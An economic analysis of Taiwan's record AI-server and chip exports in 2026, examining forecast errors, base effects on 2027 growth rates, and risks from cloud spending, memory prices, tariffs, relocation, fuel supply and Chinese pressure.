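None of the four results fell within the expected range, even though the ministries were forecasting only about a month ahead. Three of the forecasts were too low. August's orders also beat expectations. The economic affairs ministry said cloud companies were ordering more AI chips of their own design, which Taiwanese design firms help to develop, and that it had not fully included this demand, 卡優新聞網 reports. September's orders exceeded the estimates of analysts polled by Reuters, according to trend's *KI-Boom beschert Taiwan Rekord bei Exportaufträgen* (2026).

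An error of 6 percent in either direction would put November's exports between US$90 billion and US$101 billion. The full-year forecast is much safer. If November's exports are US$90 billion, the total will pass US$900 billion as long as December's exports exceed US$47.5 billion, and even February's were higher than that. A total of about US$950 billion is more likely.

The ministries' recent errors are little evidence of whether they would foresee a downturn. Forecasters who mostly extend the latest trend will underestimate exports while growth is accelerating and overestimate them once exports start to fall. In September the finance ministry's statistics director, Beatrice Tsai, said fourth-quarter exports might average as much as US$83 billion a month, Taipei Times reported. October's exports were US$14 billion higher than that.

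### Why growth rates will fall in 2027

Year-on-year growth will slow in 2027 even if Taiwan keeps exporting as much as it did in October 2026. The table assumes exports of US$96.76 billion a month from November 2026 on.

| 2027 | Same month of 2026 (US$ billion) | Growth if exports stay at October's level (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| January | 65.77 | 47 |
| March | 80.18 | 21 |
| August | 82.40 | 17 |
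| September | 87.22 | 11 |
| October | 96.76 | 0 |

In this example, exports would grow 22 percent in 2027 to US$1,161 billion, after growing about 48 percent in 2026. News outlets would report in autumn 2027 that growth had stopped, even though exports had been at a record level all year.

Taiwan would have to export US$154 billion in October 2027 to repeat the 58.9 percent growth of October 2026. Prices were 26 percent higher in October 2026 than a year before, which raised the growth rate, but they will add nothing to growth in October 2027 if they stay at that level. A falling growth rate is therefore poor evidence that the boom is ending. A seasonally adjusted fall in the dollar value of exports over several months would be much better evidence.

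### How far exports have fallen before

Taiwan's exports fell about 17 percent in 2001, from roughly US$150 billion to US$125 billion, and the economy shrank. During the dot-com boom, telecoms and internet companies had bought far more equipment than they needed. Internet use kept growing throughout the slump, as these companies had predicted, but they already had enough equipment to handle it. Taiwan's annual exports did not pass their 2000 level until 2004.

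The slump of 2022 and 2023 was shallower, but it came quickly. In July 2022 exports were about 14 percent higher than a year earlier, and by November they were about 13 percent lower. They fell about 10 percent in 2023, and in June, the worst month, they were down about 23 percent from a year earlier. Monthly exports set a new record in August 2024, so the recovery took about two years.

If exports reach US$950 billion in 2026 and then fall 17 percent, as they did in 2001, they will still be close to US$790 billion, nearly a quarter more than in 2025. That fall would undo only about half of 2026's growth. The next slump could be worse than 2001's, because exports have risen much faster this time and higher prices account for a large part of the rise.

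### If cloud companies buy less

Taiwan sells the machines that add computing capacity, so its exports depend on how much capacity customers add each year. Suppose a cloud company adds 500 racks in each of the next two years and 300 in the third. Its capacity grows every year, but Taiwan's sales to it are flat in the second year and fall 40 percent in the third.

Taiwan's export growth could slow or reverse if cloud companies decided to expand more slowly, even if they remained confident in AI. A handful of American companies place most of the large orders, so a change of plan at one or two of them would show up in Taiwan's figures within months.

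Worries about an AI bubble had unsettled stock markets by August 2026. Tsai replied that Taiwanese suppliers were still optimistic and that TSMC had raised its sales forecast and investment budget for the year, Focus Taiwan reported. TSMC knows its customers' plans better than almost anyone, and it would lose a lot of money by building factories that nobody needed. But equipment makers were also confident in 2000 because their customers were telling them to expect more orders.

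Sales were strong going into November. Hon Hai and Quanta both reported record revenue for October, according to 三立新聞網's *10月營收總盤點 這21檔豐收後市佳* (2026).

### If components become cheaper

Lower prices would reduce the value of exports even if factories shipped as much as before. October's exports would have been worth 21 percent less at the prices of a year earlier. Export prices probably won't all fall that far, but memory prices have risen severalfold, and they collapsed after earlier shortages.

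A fall in memory prices would reduce Taiwan's income by less than its exports, because Taiwan buys most of its memory abroad. Morgan Stanley estimates that a Vera Rubin rack costs US$7.8 million, including US$2 million of memory. If memory prices halved, the export value of each rack would fall by about US$1 million, or 13 percent, and Taiwan's imports would fall by nearly the same amount. Taiwanese companies that make memory or hold large stocks of it would lose money, and server makers could gain. Cheaper memory might also increase the number of servers sold, since shortages held back shipments in 2026.

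Falling processor prices would be more serious for Taiwan. TSMC earns its income from making processors, and a price cut would probably mean customers wanted fewer chips or had found another supplier. There was no sign of either by early December.

### The bad news of November

Several reports in November 2026 hurt the shares of AI suppliers:

- On 2 November, Kioxia, a Japanese maker of flash memory, gave a cautious forecast for the final quarter. Shares in Micron, an American memory maker, fell 4 percent, according to Moadel (2026), in *Micron Falls 4% as Kioxia's Cautious Outlook Hits Memory Stocks*.
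- On 5 November, Micron lost 17.5 percent in a day and Nvidia just over 9 percent, EconoTimes' *Micron Shares Drop 17.5% as Chip and Storage Stocks Retreat* (2026) reports.
- On 12 November, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports about his private life that raised security questions. Nvidia's board refused to take him back and then reversed its decision on 23 November, according to Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang pulls off an unlikely comeback*. The shares rose 31.5 percent in a day on his return, CNA's *Jensen Huang’s stunning return as Nvidia CEO* (2026) reports.
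- On 20 November, Micron shares were down about 14 percent at one point in German trading, amid a warning about flash-memory prices in 2027, according to AktienCheck's *Micron-Aktie* (2026).
- On 25 November, the market research firm TrendForce lowered its outlook for memory because Chinese cloud companies had cut their orders for 2027. Micron fell another 7 percent, which took its loss over a month to 33 percent, according to Moadel (2026), in *Micron Falls 7% as a Weaker DRAM Outlook and New Tariffs Hit*.

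Micron's shares fell while its business was still booming, as investors worried about what would follow. Its latest quarterly revenue was US$54.23 billion, almost five times as much as a year earlier, and it expected US$61.5 billion in the next quarter. TrendForce still expected a DRAM shortage in 2027, but with smaller price increases that might stop in the second half of the year. Under that forecast, prices would stay high but rise more slowly, which would remove one source of growth from Taiwan's exports without reducing their level.

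The cut in Chinese orders is a more direct sign that demand could weaken. But US export controls already keep the most powerful AI servers out of China, so Chinese cloud companies are not the main buyers of the servers driving Taiwan's export growth.

Taiwan's latest export orders show no decline, but customers placed them before November's bad news, so they cannot show how customers reacted to it. *10月外銷訂單金額1238億美元再創新高 11月利空不斷仍看旺* (鍾, 2026) reported record orders in October and a strong outlook despite the November news. South Korea's record November exports don't settle the question either, because buyers had ordered most of those goods earlier. Taiwan's November orders, due later in December, will be the first that could show a reaction.

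### New tariffs and tighter controls

A tariff on servers would reduce the number an American company could buy on a given budget. At US$7.8 million each, a company with US$1 billion could buy 128 Vera Rubin racks. A 25 percent tariff would raise the price to US$9.75 million, and the company could buy 102. Taiwan's sales to that customer would fall by a fifth unless the customer spent more or the supplier cut its price.

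The tariff that the US trade representative proposed in November would not apply to most of this trade. The proposed exemptions cover servers, laptops, computer parts, routers and switches, according to TVBS's *產能過剩301調查 對台課15%未達標恐飆25% 報告點名半導體*. The fallback rate of 25 percent might still apply to it, because Taiwan's trade negotiators described that rate as a tariff on all of a country's products, according to 台灣好新聞's *美公布「結構性產能過剩」301條款調查結果* (2026).

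The US government is considering a wider chip tariff, which is a bigger risk. TVBS reported in November that President Trump had threatened a 200 percent tariff in two years.

In July, the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research argued that US tariffs would do little harm to advanced chipmaking, according to TechNews' *美 301 關稅 24 日上路，專家：對半導體產業影響有限* (2026). American buyers have few other suppliers, so a tariff would mostly raise costs for American AI companies. This argument is strong for the next year or two but weaker over a longer period, because the US trade representative's November report treats the concentration of chipmaking in Taiwan as a threat to American economic security, and tariffs are one way to push factories elsewhere.

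Export controls can stop a sale, whereas a customer can choose to pay a tariff. The November rules put some sales to South-East Asia at risk, although some of the lost demand may move to exempt American cloud companies.

### Elections and local opposition

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November's midterm elections, which 何 says has made the pace of AI development less certain. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and President Trump can veto its bills, so it is unlikely to restrict data centres quickly, but its committees can hold hearings and put pressure on companies sooner.

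State and local governments could have more effect. Residents in many parts of the United States oppose new data centres because they fear higher electricity bills, heavy water use and noise. Some local governments have delayed or rejected projects. 何 adds that land and power are becoming more expensive and approvals are slow, which could make American companies more cautious about investing.

Delays in opening data centers could slow Taiwan's exports if they affected many sites at once. A cloud company may be able to send servers meant for one delayed building to another site, so opposition to a single project hardly affects Taiwan. If many sites were delayed, companies would be unlikely to buy servers and store them for long, because servers lose value quickly as better models appear.

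### If production moves abroad

Taiwan's exports could slow even if world demand keeps growing, because Taiwanese companies that open server or chip factories abroad could make products there that they would otherwise have exported from Taiwan.

The order figures don't yet show production moving out of Taiwan. Companies expected to make 45.7 percent of August's orders abroad, 2.3 percentage points more than a year earlier. In September the share was 49.3 percent, down 2.9 points from a year earlier because makers of information and communication products were doing more of their work in Taiwan, 黃 reports. Over the two months combined, factories in Taiwan were due to fill about 52 percent of orders in both years, and the value of those orders rose by more than two-thirds.

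This risk is likely to develop over years, because companies need time to build factories and train staff. It threatens Taiwan's exports more than its income. A slow loss of share could be hard to notice while the market is growing. It could then make the next downturn worse if companies closed their older Taiwanese production lines first.

### If fuel stops arriving

Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, and natural gas has generated about half its electricity in recent years. The gas arrives by ship as a very cold liquid that is hard to store, and Taiwan usually holds about two weeks' supply or less. Its oil and coal reserves last longer.

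Chip factories are especially vulnerable to power cuts. Wafers spend months in production, and a sudden loss of power can ruin many of the ones being processed. Back-up generators protect the most sensitive equipment, but they can't run a whole factory for weeks. The government would probably cut power to other users first, but a long shortage would still limit chip production.

Oil prices rose sharply when energy shipments from the Middle East were disrupted in 2026, but Taiwan's exports still reached new records in September and October. Taiwan can evidently afford expensive fuel during an export boom. This does not show what would happen if tankers could not reach its ports for several weeks.

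### Chinese pressure

China claims Taiwan as its territory and has not ruled out using force. A blockade, or inspections that frightened off shipping companies and insurers, could stop fuel from arriving and exports from leaving. AI servers mostly travel by air, so closing the airspace alone would hold up many of them. Exports would then fall by much more than the 10 or 17 percent of past slumps, and foreign customers could not quickly replace the chips.

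Chinese forces held large exercises around Taiwan in May and October 2024 and April 2025, and Taiwan's exports grew in all three months. That record is reassuring about exercises, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a blockade is, because there hasn't been one since Taiwan began making most of the world's advanced chips.

Some people argue that the chip industry protects Taiwan, because China would badly damage its own economy by cutting off the supply. China and Hong Kong bought about US$180 billion of Taiwanese goods, largely electronics, in the first ten months of 2026. The argument holds only if Chinese leaders would put economic costs first, and it will weaken as China makes more of its own chips and the United States gets more of its supply from Arizona.

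China could also use trade to put pressure on Taiwan. It has already banned some Taiwanese foods and withdrawn tariff concessions on petrochemicals and other goods, but it has not restricted the chips that its own factories need. Limiting the materials it sells to Taiwan may be more effective. Between 2017 and 2025, Taiwan's imports of Chinese goods for use in manufacturing rose by US$31 billion, or 93 percent, according to US figures reported by TVBS. If China withheld a material that was hard to replace, it could slow Taiwan's factories without using its navy.

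### Does Taiwan depend too much on one industry?

Glenn Tiffert, a researcher at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told a forum in Taipei that chips had been very good for Taiwan but that it risked relying on them too heavily. He advised Taiwan to keep resources for other industries and to expand chip production with trusted partners abroad, the Taipei Times reported.

The figures support his concern. The two technology categories' share of exports rose from about 72 percent in the first nine months of 2025 to 79 percent a year later. The US report puts chipmaking at 20.7 percent of Taiwan's GDP in 2024 and goods exports at 69.5 percent of GDP in 2025. If the value added by chipmakers fell by a fifth, GDP would fall by about 4 percent, before counting the effect on suppliers or consumer spending. Chipmakers also compete with other companies for engineers, land and electricity, so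 a long boom can weaken the industries that Taiwan would need in a slump.

Tsai is more optimistic. She said in September that AI was spreading into more technology sectors and helping the world economy withstand shocks such as tariff uncertainty. In August she said the long-term trend was still upward. If businesses are only beginning to use AI, as this view implies, one year of weak orders would be a pause in a much longer expansion, and Taiwan would lose more by holding back than by accepting a few bad years.

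TSMC can make the cloud companies' own chips as well as Nvidia's, and this spread of demand reduces risk. The growth in other industries offers less protection. In September, orders for base metals rose 29.7 percent and those for machinery 21.5 percent, according to 黃. Copper foil and the copper-clad sheets used in circuit boards contributed to the first increase, and chipmaking equipment contributed to the second. The makers of these products would lose orders at the same time as TSMC if AI investment fell.

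One of Tiffert's two recommendations, building chip factories abroad, would protect customers and Taiwanese companies from a disaster in Taiwan, but it would reduce Taiwan's own exports. The other, strengthening industries outside technology, would do more for people who work in Taiwan but take much longer.
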